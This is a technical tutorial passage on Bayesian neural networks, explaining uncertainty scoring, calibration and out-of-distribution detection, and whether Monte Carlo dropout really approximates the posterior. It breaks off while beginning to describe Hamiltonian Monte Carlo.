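# Monte Carlo dropout and full Bayesian neural networks: accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs

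## What a Bayesian neural network predicts and how its uncertainty is scored

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the examples, and every later prediction uses that setting. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and predicts by averaging over it. The spread of the predictions from different weight settings measures uncertainty, because when plausible settings disagree, the training data have not determined the answer. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace the approach to work by MacKay (1992) and Neal (1995).

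The long-standing problem with Bayesian neural networks is how much computation they need. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) presents Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) as a substitute that needs little computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units. MC dropout keeps it on at prediction time, so that several passes through one network give several answers. Other methods fit or sample the weight distribution itself, which takes anywhere from a modest to a prohibitive amount of computation.

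### One network, far from its data

The case for averaging starts from a defect of the ordinary classifier. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $f_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

The largest of these is the network's confidence. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and the logits are straight-line functions of the input inside each one. A ray leading away from the data eventually stays within one region. There, the gap between the top two logits grows in proportion to distance, and the softmax pushes the confidence towards 1.

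Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in almost every direction, scaling the input up far enough gives some class a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, for any $\epsilon > 0$. The theorem requires that no two classes share the same linear part in any region, and they argue that a normally trained network would almost always meet this condition. Leaving constant terms aside, if the logit gap between two classes is 2, the confidence is 0.88; three times as far out, the gap is 6 and the confidence is 0.998. Dividing all logits by a fixed "temperature", a common remedy for overconfidence, only makes the same increase happen further out. The theorem assumes inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values are bounded, so it suggests a risk of overconfidence on images without proving it.

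Averaging might help because many weight settings fit the training data about equally well. Their predictions must roughly match near the data but can differ widely elsewhere. If half of the settings give class 1 a probability of 0.9999 at a point far from the data and the other half give it 0.0001, the average is 0.5, although every setting is nearly certain. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with an idealised two-class problem in which one fitted curve puts a distant point in class 1 with probability 1, while the full range of plausible curves leaves its class uncertain.

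That is a sketch, and averaging reduces overconfidence only if the weight settings disagree. If fifty settings extrapolate in the same way, their average is as overconfident as any one of them. Overconfidence can also be reduced in a network with a single setting of the weights. Hein and colleagues trained such networks to give near-uniform probabilities on noise images, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra output class which, in ReLU networks, provably dominates the original classes far from the data. The Bayesian approach provides a rule for which settings to average and how much each should count.

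### The posterior and the predictive distribution

The rule is Bayes' rule. Write $w$ for the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The prior $p(w)$ describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive; a common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that it integrates to one. Ordinary training, which minimises a classification loss with a penalty on large weights, amounts to looking for a peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior and ignoring the rest of the distribution.

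To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, the Bayesian network averages over all weights, each counted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

This is the predictive distribution. For a neural network neither the integral nor the rescaling constant $p(\mathcal{D})$ has a closed form. Both run over every possible weight setting, in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights, often millions, and the posterior has many separate peaks. In practice the integral becomes an average over $M$ samples,

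$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m),$$

and the difficulty moves into obtaining samples $w_m$ that really come from the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this about as carefully as anyone has, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that converges to the true posterior if it runs long enough. They report that a single sample can cost tens of thousands of training epochs, that is, full passes over the training set. They present their samples as a reference for judging cheaper methods and explicitly not as a practical recipe.

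"Full posterior methods" here means HMC, its stochastic-gradient variants that need less computation, Gaussian variational inference (VI) and the Laplace approximation. They are "full" because they approximate a distribution over the weights themselves, but the approximations are imperfect. VI and the Laplace approximation usually fit a single Gaussian to a posterior that has many peaks, and the stochastic-gradient samplers are biased. Even HMC is exact only in the limit. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) examined the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had published for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the independent runs, or chains, on corrupted versions of the test images. On some corruptions the chains' accuracy differed by up to 8%, well beyond the variation within any one chain, and one chain was less robust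 than the other two on every corruption. Chains that had all converged to the same posterior should not differ this much, so HMC is a slightly unreliable reference, though still the best available.

### Splitting the uncertainty

A 50–50 prediction can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and a single cat. It does poorly on cats because it has seen only one, and more pictures of cats would fix this.

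For classification the standard way to separate the two uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$H\big[\,p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\,\big] = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[\,p(y \mid x, w)\,]\big] + I(y; w \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average entropy of the individual passes and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much we would learn about the label by knowing the right weights. It represents epistemic uncertainty and equals the total uncertainty minus the expected entropy.

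With two classes and natural logarithms, three sets of passes show how the split behaves. All three average to (0.5, 0.5).

| What the passes give | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half (0.99, 0.01), half (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Half (0.6, 0.4), half (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

Total entropy cannot distinguish these cases. In the top row, every weight setting gives the classes equal probabilities. In the middle row, each setting gives one class a probability near 1, but the class differs between settings, which indicates missing knowledge. This also happens in real networks. For some CIFAR-10 test images, the probability of the true label swung between near 0 and near 1 along the HMC chain of Izmailov and colleagues.

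In the bottom row, half the passes prefer one class and half the other, yet the mutual information is almost zero. Gillis and Trappenberg report a known criticism by Wimmer and colleagues (2023) that mutual information stays low when the individual predictions are diffuse but distinct, even though they disagree. They also call the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty a modelling convention, not a property of the data. For example, red and green apples look alike in black-and-white photographs, so a model of those photographs treats the confusion as irreducible noise, but adding colour removes it. When comparing methods, it also matters which distribution the passes came from. Mutual information computed from MC dropout measures disagreement among dropout's randomly thinned networks, which need not match disagreement under the posterior.

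When the target is a number and each pass gives a mean and a variance, the split is simpler. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. For example, two passes with means 10 and 14, each with variance 1, give an aleatoric part of 1 and an epistemic part of 4, for a total variance of 5.

### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the class with the highest predicted probability is correct. A correct prediction counts the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%.

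Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks at the probability that the model gave to the true label:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better. A probability of 0.8 on the true label gives an NLL of 0.22, while a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can greatly worsen the average. NLL is a proper scoring rule, so only the true probabilities give the best expected score. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. It averages the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome coded as ones and zeros. Some papers report log-likelihood, which is NLL with the sign reversed.

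Calibration asks whether stated confidence matches observed frequency. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

For example, a model might make 100 predictions that fall into two bins. In the first bin, 60 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and 51 (85%) are right, so the gap is 0.10. In the second, 40 have a confidence of 0.60 and 26 (65%) are right, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but these errors do not cancel because ECE averages the absolute gaps. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a single bin can cancel, which is one reason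 ECE depends on how the bins are chosen.

Accuracy, NLL and ECE all need a correct label to compare with, so they apply under distribution shift but not to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Under distribution shift, the inputs change while the set of possible labels stays the same. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may be given blurred photographs or drawings, each of which still has a correct label. An OOD input is of a kind absent from training. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. Neither label is correct, so the useful response is to flag the picture. Researchers do not always use these terms consistently. Valdenegro-Toro counts new classes as one form of shift, and Izmailov and colleagues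 use "OOD robustness" to mean accuracy on corrupted images.

The standard measure of OOD detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.6, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score does not change it.

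The score can be total entropy, mutual information or one minus the confidence. Total entropy is as high for the smudged digit as for an input on which the weight settings give conflicting predictions, so it can flag familiar but ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones.

### What a good score leaves open

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro describes the degenerate case of a classifier whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. Since 77 of the 100 predictions above are correct, replacing every confidence with 0.77 lowers the ECE from 0.08 to zero. With two classes, even the NLL improves slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54, because the original model was overconfident in its upper bin. But the new model gives every input, including the bird, the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

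An ordinary model can also be well calibrated on its test set but overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, because test-set calibration constrains confidence only on similar inputs. A low ECE does not rule out the extreme confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs far from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg note that rescaling a trained network's confidence improves calibration on familiar data but does not by itself help with unfamiliar data.

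Izmailov and colleagues warn at the start of their study that high scores are also weak evidence that a method has approximated the posterior well. The scores compare predictions with actual outcomes, not with the posterior, which follows from the network, the prior and the training data. If the prior suits the problem badly, the exact posterior can predict badly, and a crude approximation may do better because it differs from that posterior. In their experiments, VI was particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. Yet they found that standard VI was further from HMC's predictive distribution than deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. HMC, the closest approximation to the true posterior in the study, did worst of all the methods they tried on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

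## How dropout is turned into approximate Bayesian inference

MC dropout is a simple procedure that leaves training unchanged and alters only the prediction step. Gal and Ghahramani argued that the outputs of its repeated forward passes approximate the predictive distribution of a Bayesian neural network. Their argument has gaps, and later authors disagree about how much of it holds.

### Training and prediction, step by step

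Dropout began as a guard against overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set that do not recur in new data. Training repeats four steps:

1. For each training example, draw a random mask $z$ with one entry per unit. An entry is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Multiply each unit's output by its entry, so that a 0 removes the unit, and compute the network's prediction $\hat{y}$.
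3. Compute the loss and its gradient with the same mask in place.
4. Adjust the weights slightly and start again with new masks.

Throughout, $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, so the dropout rate is $1-p$. The loss has a term for fit and a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda \sum_i \big(\|M_i\|^2 + \|b_i\|^2\big)$$

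Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $E$ is the error on one example, $M_i$ is the matrix of learned weights in layer $i$, $b_i$ holds that layer's constant offsets (biases), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

At prediction time, ordinary dropout removes the masks, multiplies the weights by $p$ to compensate, and runs the network once. MC dropout draws fresh masks and runs it $T$ times. For a numerical target, the prediction and its variance are

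$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t, \qquad \text{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2 - \bar{y}^2$$

The precision $\tau$ is the inverse of the noise variance, so $\tau^{-1}$ is the aleatoric part of the predictive variance. The variance across the forward passes serves as the epistemic part.

A single ReLU unit shows how the two kinds of prediction differ. Suppose its input is $3z_1 - 4z_2$ and $p = 0.5$. The four possible masks are equally likely and give outputs of 0, 3, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the variance is 1.69. Ordinary dropout instead halves the weights, so the unit receives $1.5 - 2$ and outputs 0 with no variance.

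For classification, the user averages the softmax probabilities of the passes and computes the entropies described earlier. Gal and Ghahramani tried this on twelve increasingly rotated images of a handwritten 1, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer and 100 passes per image. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. The softmax outputs for the two images labelled as 5 varied widely between passes, and Gal and Ghahramani suggest that a system should ask a person for the label when this happens.

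"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" used 1,000 passes for its plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. With ten passes, the random error in the mean is about a third of the spread between passes. The passes are independent, so they can run in parallel.

### From dropout to a variational objective

Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout training already performs variational inference. VI picks, from a simple family of distributions $q$, the one closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

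$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw,$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and large when $q$ puts probability where $p$ has little.

The model starts as a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its covariance function determines how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree. Averaging over a finite number of random hidden units approximates this covariance function. Each layer of the process then becomes a layer of an ordinary network whose weights have a Gaussian prior with variance $1/l^2$, where $l$ is the prior length-scale. A large $l$ keeps the weights near zero and favours smooth functions.

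The approximating family is dropout itself. The random weight matrix of layer $i$ is

$$W_i = M_i\,\text{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

The matrix $\text{diag}(z_i)$ has the mask on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $M_i$ by it sets column $j$ to zero whenever $z_{i,j} = 0$, which removes every weight leading out of unit $j$. Each draw from $q$ is therefore one masked network, and fitting $q$ means choosing the matrices $M_i$.

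Nobody can compute the divergence from the posterior directly, but Bayes' rule splits it into manageable parts:

$$\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big) = -\int q(w)\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,dw + \text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big) + \log p(\mathcal{D})$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so it is enough to minimise the other two. The integral measures fit to the data and is a sum over training examples. Sampling one random mask per example gives an estimate of it that is right on average. Dropout training computes exactly this estimate when it evaluates the loss under a fresh mask.

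The remaining term, the divergence from the prior, has to become weight decay. In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani replace each of dropout's two possible values for a column by a narrow Gaussian of width $\sigma$. A column of weights is then near its learned value $m_j$ with probability $p$ and near zero otherwise. The divergence between such a mixture and the Gaussian prior has no exact formula. For wide layers and small $\sigma$, they approximate it by the weighted average of the divergences of the two components, up to a constant. For a component centred on $m$ with $K$ weights, the divergence is

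$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(l^2\|m\|^2 + K l^2\sigma^2 - K - K\log(l^2\sigma^2)\big)$$

Only the term $l^2\|m\|^2$ depends on the centre. The centre is $m_j$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so the average contains $\tfrac{1}{2}p\,l^2\|m_j\|^2$. Summing this term over the columns gives $\tfrac{1}{2}p_i l^2\|M_i\|^2$ per layer, a penalty on squared weights.

Dividing the whole objective by $\tau N$ makes the fit term half the average squared error, plus a constant, and the penalty becomes $\frac{p_i l^2}{2\tau N}\|M_i\|^2$. This matches the dropout loss if $\lambda = p\,l^2/(2N\tau)$, or equivalently

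$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

The biases have no mask, so their penalty lacks the factor $p$. An exact match therefore needs a slightly different weight decay for them.

### What the user sets by hand

| Symbol | What it does | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $M_i$ | Learned weights of layer $i$ | Training |
| $z_i$ | Mask that keeps or drops units | Random draw in every pass |
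| $p$ | Probability of keeping a unit | The user |
| $l$ | Length-scale of the prior | The user |
| $\lambda$ | Strength of weight decay | The user, or the formula once $\tau$ is known |
| $\tau$ | Inverse noise variance | The formula, or a search on held-out data |
| $T$ | Number of passes | The user |

The formula for $\tau$ gives a trained network's noise level only after the user has chosen $l$. With $p = 0.8$, $N = 1{,}000$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and $l = 1$, it gives $\tau = 4$ and a noise variance of 0.25. With $l = 2$, the same network has $\tau = 16$ and a noise variance of 0.06. The weight decay determines only the ratio of $l^2$ to $\tau$, so the aleatoric part of the error bar depends on a prior the user picked. In their regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani set $l$ to 0.01 for most datasets, based on the range of the data, and searched for the $\tau$ that gave the best likelihood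 on held-out examples. They used small dropout rates, 0.05 and 0.005, because the networks had only 50 units. Classification doesn't have this problem, because $\tau$ is 1.

The dropout rate affects epistemic uncertainty, but the weights can partly adapt to it during training. When Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on atmospheric carbon dioxide readings, the uncertainties differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable at the end. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016), which derives the same link between dropout and VI, therefore goes a little too far in warning that the chosen rate effectively fixes the uncertainty in advance. However, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) point out in *Concrete Dropout* that at a fixed rate a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink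 them far without fitting the data worse.

### Learning the dropout rate

When each layer has its own dropout rate, the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with depth. Testing five candidate rates in each of six layers would require 15,625 training runs. Gal and colleagues instead learn the rates by gradient descent along with the weights, which requires two changes to ordinary dropout.

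The first change restores a term that the derivation above could ignore while $p$ was fixed. For a layer with $K$ input units, the divergence from the prior is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2 - K\,\mathcal{H}(p), \qquad \mathcal{H}(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so this term pulls the dropout rate towards one half. The fit term usually pulls the other way, because masks add noise to the predictions. Large layers push the rate up, and large datasets push it down because the loss divides the entropy term by $N$.

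The other change deals with the masks, which jump between 0 and 1 and so have no useful gradient with respect to $p$. Concrete Dropout replaces each entry by a smooth function of a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{z} = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{1}{t}\big(\log p - \log(1-p) + \log u - \log(1-u)\big)\Big)$$

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the temperature $t$ controls how sharply it switches between the two. With $p = 0.8$ and $t = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a value within a millionth of 1, while $u = 0.1$ gives about 0.0003. Only draws close to $u = 0.2$ give intermediate values. The entry is therefore usually close to 0 or 1, but it now varies smoothly with $p$.

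On synthetic data from a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, the method reached 98.6% accuracy, the same as hand-tuned dropout. On a road-scene task that requires labeling every pixel, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 67.4%, compared with 67.2% for a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and 65.8% without dropout. These gains are small, and the main benefit is that the user no longer has to tune the rates. Calibration on the road scenes also improved.

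The learned rates varied widely between layers. In the road-scene network, the first and middle layers became nearly deterministic, and a layer with a rate of zero adds nothing to the spread. The user still has to supply $l$. *BFBrain* (2023), a software package that uses Concrete Dropout to choose new training examples, argues on theoretical grounds for learning the rate, because leaving it untuned only partially minimises the divergence from the posterior.

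### Gaussian dropout and its prior

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, derived a Bayesian interpretation of dropout using Gaussian noise instead of a binary mask. Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit's output by a random number with mean 1 and variance $\alpha = (1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. An ordinary dropout mask rescaled by $1/p$ has the same mean and variance. A dropout rate of 0.5 corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and a rate of 0.2 to $\alpha = 0.25$.

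If the noise is independent for each weight, a weight with learned value $\theta$ has the distribution $\mathcal{N}(\theta, \alpha\theta^2)$. This distribution is continuous, unlike the one in MC dropout, and Kingma and colleagues treat it as the approximate posterior. Ordinary Gaussian dropout training has no weight decay, so it is a case of VI only if the divergence from the prior does not depend on $\theta$. They show that only the log-uniform prior, $p(w) \propto 1/|w|$, meets this condition. With this prior, they can learn $\alpha$ for each layer, unit or weight, and they call the result variational dropout.

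Drawing separate weights for every example in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million random numbers per example. The sums that reach the next layer are themselves Gaussian, so it is enough to draw those 1,000 sums directly. "Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick" reports that this cut a training epoch from 1,635 seconds to 7.4 in its implementation.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, classification error was no higher with learned noise than with fixed noise, and the gains were clearest in small networks. Two adjustments fit the theory less well: $\alpha$ was capped at 1 because training got stuck at larger values, and the divergence term was divided by three to get the best results.

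The prior $1/|w|$ leaves standard networks with no posterior to approximate. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) show this in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, extending a proof from their workshop paper *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017). The function $1/|w|$ has infinite area around zero, so no constant can make it a probability distribution. Such "improper" priors are sometimes harmless, because the likelihood can make the posterior finite. But a network with a weight of exactly zero still gives the data some positive likelihood, so the product of prior and likelihood also has infinite area around zero.

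Cutting the prior off at very small and very large weights does not fix it. Hron and colleagues give the example of a logistic regression with one weight and one observation, where the posterior mean depends on the cut-off and hardly at all on the data. If the prior allows absolute values from $e^{-3}$ to $e^{3}$ (about 0.05 to 20), their formula gives a posterior mean of 3.1. With limits of $e^{-6}$ and $e^{6}$, the mean is 33.5. By widening the limits at different speeds, they can make the mean converge to zero, to any positive number or to infinity.

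Yet the training objective is well behaved. They prove that its divergence term always pulls the means towards zero and the variances upwards, while the fit term pulls towards the weights that best explain the data. They therefore suggest treating variational dropout as maximum likelihood with a penalty. Because a penalty can have any strength, the division by three in the earlier experiments is then acceptable. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) instead replaces the log-uniform prior with a proper one, which makes the divergence finite.

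### A divergence that is infinite

MC dropout has a valid posterior because it uses a Gaussian prior, but its $q$ is a problem. With $K$ droppable units there are $2^K$ masks, so $q$ puts all its probability on at most $2^K$ points in weight space. The posterior is continuous and gives any finite set of points probability zero. The KL divergence requires $q$ to put no probability where the posterior has none, but dropout's $q$ puts all its probability there. Hron and colleagues call the divergence undefined, and Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, calls it infinite, so in either case training cannot minimise it.

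Gal and Ghahramani had noticed this problem, and they answer it with the narrow Gaussians from the derivation. For one weight with a standard Gaussian prior and an approximating Gaussian centred on $m = 1$, the divergence is 2.3 at a width of 0.1, 4.6 at 0.01 and 6.9 at 0.001. It grows without limit as the width shrinks, but the part that depends on $m$ is always $m^2/2$, so the growth does not affect where training puts the weights. They suggest stopping at a width of about $10^{-33}$, which is small enough for a computer to treat the noise as zero while the divergence stays finite.

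This makes the objective valid, but it also makes the divergence from the prior very large. At that width, each weight adds about 75 to the divergence, so a network with a million weights has a divergence of about 75 million. By comparison, guessing uniformly among the ten digits for all 60,000 MNIST training images gives a log-likelihood of about −138,000. Researchers usually compare models using the variational objective because it gives a useful lower bound on $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, but here the bound is far below the log-likelihood of guessing. If training could also adjust the width, it would make the Gaussians much wider, and the result would no longer be dropout. The narrow Gaussians are therefore the best members of a family that is extremely far from the posterior, as measured by the KL divergence that VI minimizes.

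In a doctoral thesis of 2016, Gal proposed another repair, which restricts both $q$ and the prior to a fine grid of values, as on a computer. Hron and colleagues put both repairs on a firm footing. They prove that as the noise shrinks or the grid gets finer, and after subtracting a quantity that grows to infinity, both lead to the same limit:

$$\text{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right]$$

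The quasi-KL divergence has the same form as the ordinary KL divergence, but for dropout $q(w)$ is the probability of a point while $p(w)$ is a density. For dropout with a Gaussian prior, it directly gives the weight decay $\tfrac{1}{2}p\,l^2\|M\|^2$ and the entropy term of Concrete Dropout. Its gradients match those of the objective that Gal and Ghahramani used.

The quasi-KL gives a sensible result in at least one case that can be solved exactly. When a Gaussian is approximated by a distribution confined to a line or plane, the best solution lies along the directions in which the Gaussian is widest, as in principal component analysis. But the quasi-KL is not a true divergence, since its minimum need not be zero, and it does not bound $\log p(\mathcal{D})$. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why users have to tune the prior's settings on held-out data. They also leave open whether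 minimising the quasi-KL gives a good approximation to the posterior.

Dropout's spread may not match the posterior's, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose the weight's posterior is a Gaussian centred on 1, and $p = 0.5$. Dropout puts half its probability at zero and the other half at a point that training can move. The quasi-KL is smallest when that point is at 1, whatever the width of the posterior, so dropout's standard deviation is 0.5 whether the posterior's is 1 or 0.01. If $p$ is learned as well, dropout's spread changes with the posterior's but doesn't match it. For posterior standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, dropout's is 0.48, 0.32 and practically zero. At a fixed rate, training searches for a set of masked networks with high posterior density on average, which is closer to finding a peak of the posterior than to measuring its width.

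### Ten weights and 1,024 points

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) tested the approximation on a problem with a known answer. They built a curve as a weighted sum of ten evenly spaced bumps, drew the weights from a standard Gaussian, and generated observations with noise of standard deviation 0.25. They gave every method the true noise level. The model is linear in its weights, so the exact posterior is a Gaussian with a simple formula.

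In a model with ten weights, MC dropout could keep or drop each weight, which gave $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible curves. None was the true curve, so the dropout distribution gave the true weights probability zero. The divergence from the exact posterior was infinite for dropout and between 0.8 and 4.2 for the five fitted Gaussian approximations.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Any finite set of points almost certainly misses the true weights, so even a thousand exact samples from the posterior would fail the same test. Ordinary training, which produces a single point, also gives an infinite divergence. The reported divergence is $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the reverse of the one that VI minimises.

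The positions of the points are a more serious problem. A sampler that draws from the exact posterior would fill in its shape as it ran longer, but dropout has only the same 1,024 points, however many passes the user makes. Training chooses only the ten numbers in the full weight vector, and the other 1,023 points are copies of that vector with some entries set to zero. With two weights and a learned vector of (2, 1), the points are (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), wherever the posterior lies. Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that dropout's many peaks are an artefact of its design, because they appear even when the posterior has only one, as in this experiment. They were responding to Gal and Ghahramani's description of the distribution as "highly multimodal", which sounds like an advantage over a single Gaussian because real posteriors have many peaks.

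The example is unfavorable to dropout because removing any one of the curve's ten bumps changes its shape. In a large network, many units do overlapping work, so a masked network may fit the data almost as well as the full one. The points are then more plausible as weight settings than in the example, but the same rule still determines their positions.

### Dropout as a different model

Le Folgoc and colleagues propose interpreting dropout as inference in a modified model that includes the masks. Each weight in this model is the product of an ordinary value and an on–off switch, which has a prior probability $p$ of being on. Dropout finds a single best setting of the ordinary values and draws the switches from their prior. This reduces to ordinary training at $p = 1$ and makes every weight zero at $p = 0$.

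Others had reached similar models earlier. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) shows that multiplying a Gaussian weight by an on–off switch gives a "spike-and-slab" prior, with a spike of probability at zero and a Gaussian elsewhere. Statisticians had long used this prior to choose which variables to include in a regression. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of multiplicative noise. It also proves that the dropout objective is a lower bound on a recognised objective for finding the best single setting of the weights after averaging over the noise.

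This reading avoids the infinite divergence because it no longer places a distribution over the ordinary values. It also shows that the method is not fully Bayesian, because dropout leaves every switch at its prior probability. A full treatment would update the switches too, so units the data clearly require would almost always stay on. With dropout, the data influence the spread of the passes only through the learned weights, or through the rates if the user learns those as well.

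### Predictions and pedigree

One can also judge MC dropout by its predictions, regardless of its derivation. Hron and colleagues come close to this position on variational dropout, arguing that losing the Bayesian interpretation need not harm accuracy or other measures of interest. HMC's poor accuracy on corrupted images also supports this position, because it shows that a good derivation does not guarantee good predictions.

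Held-out data can show whether the spread of predictions is the right size only for inputs like those in the held-out set. Users often want uncertainty estimates for inputs that nobody has labelled, and there they have to rely on theory to justify the size of the spread. The theory behind MC dropout does not justify it. Ober is right that the method does not minimise a divergence from the true posterior and would not reach that posterior even in an infinite limit. The dropout loss still matches a variational objective in the form of the quasi-KL, and averaging over masks is a well-defined way to predict.

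Error bars in regression need the right scale. In MC dropout, the scale depends on the dropout rate, the length-scale and the learned weights, so a user should check it against held-out data. Detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking inputs correctly by uncertainty, because AUROC does not depend on scale.

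## How full posterior methods fit or sample the weights

Full posterior methods use the training data to estimate where the plausible weight settings lie and how widely they spread. Some draw samples from the posterior, and others fit a Gaussian to it.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC treats the weights as the position of a moving object. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height. The height is the potential energy,

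$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \log p(w),$$

so the surface is low where the posterior is high. Up to scaling, this is the ordinary training loss, with weight decay as the prior term. Ordinary training rolls down into a valley and stops. HMC keeps pushing the puck in random directions and records where it ends up after each push.

Each weight has a momentum, and the vector $r$ of all momenta has the kinetic energy $K(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$. One iteration goes as follows:

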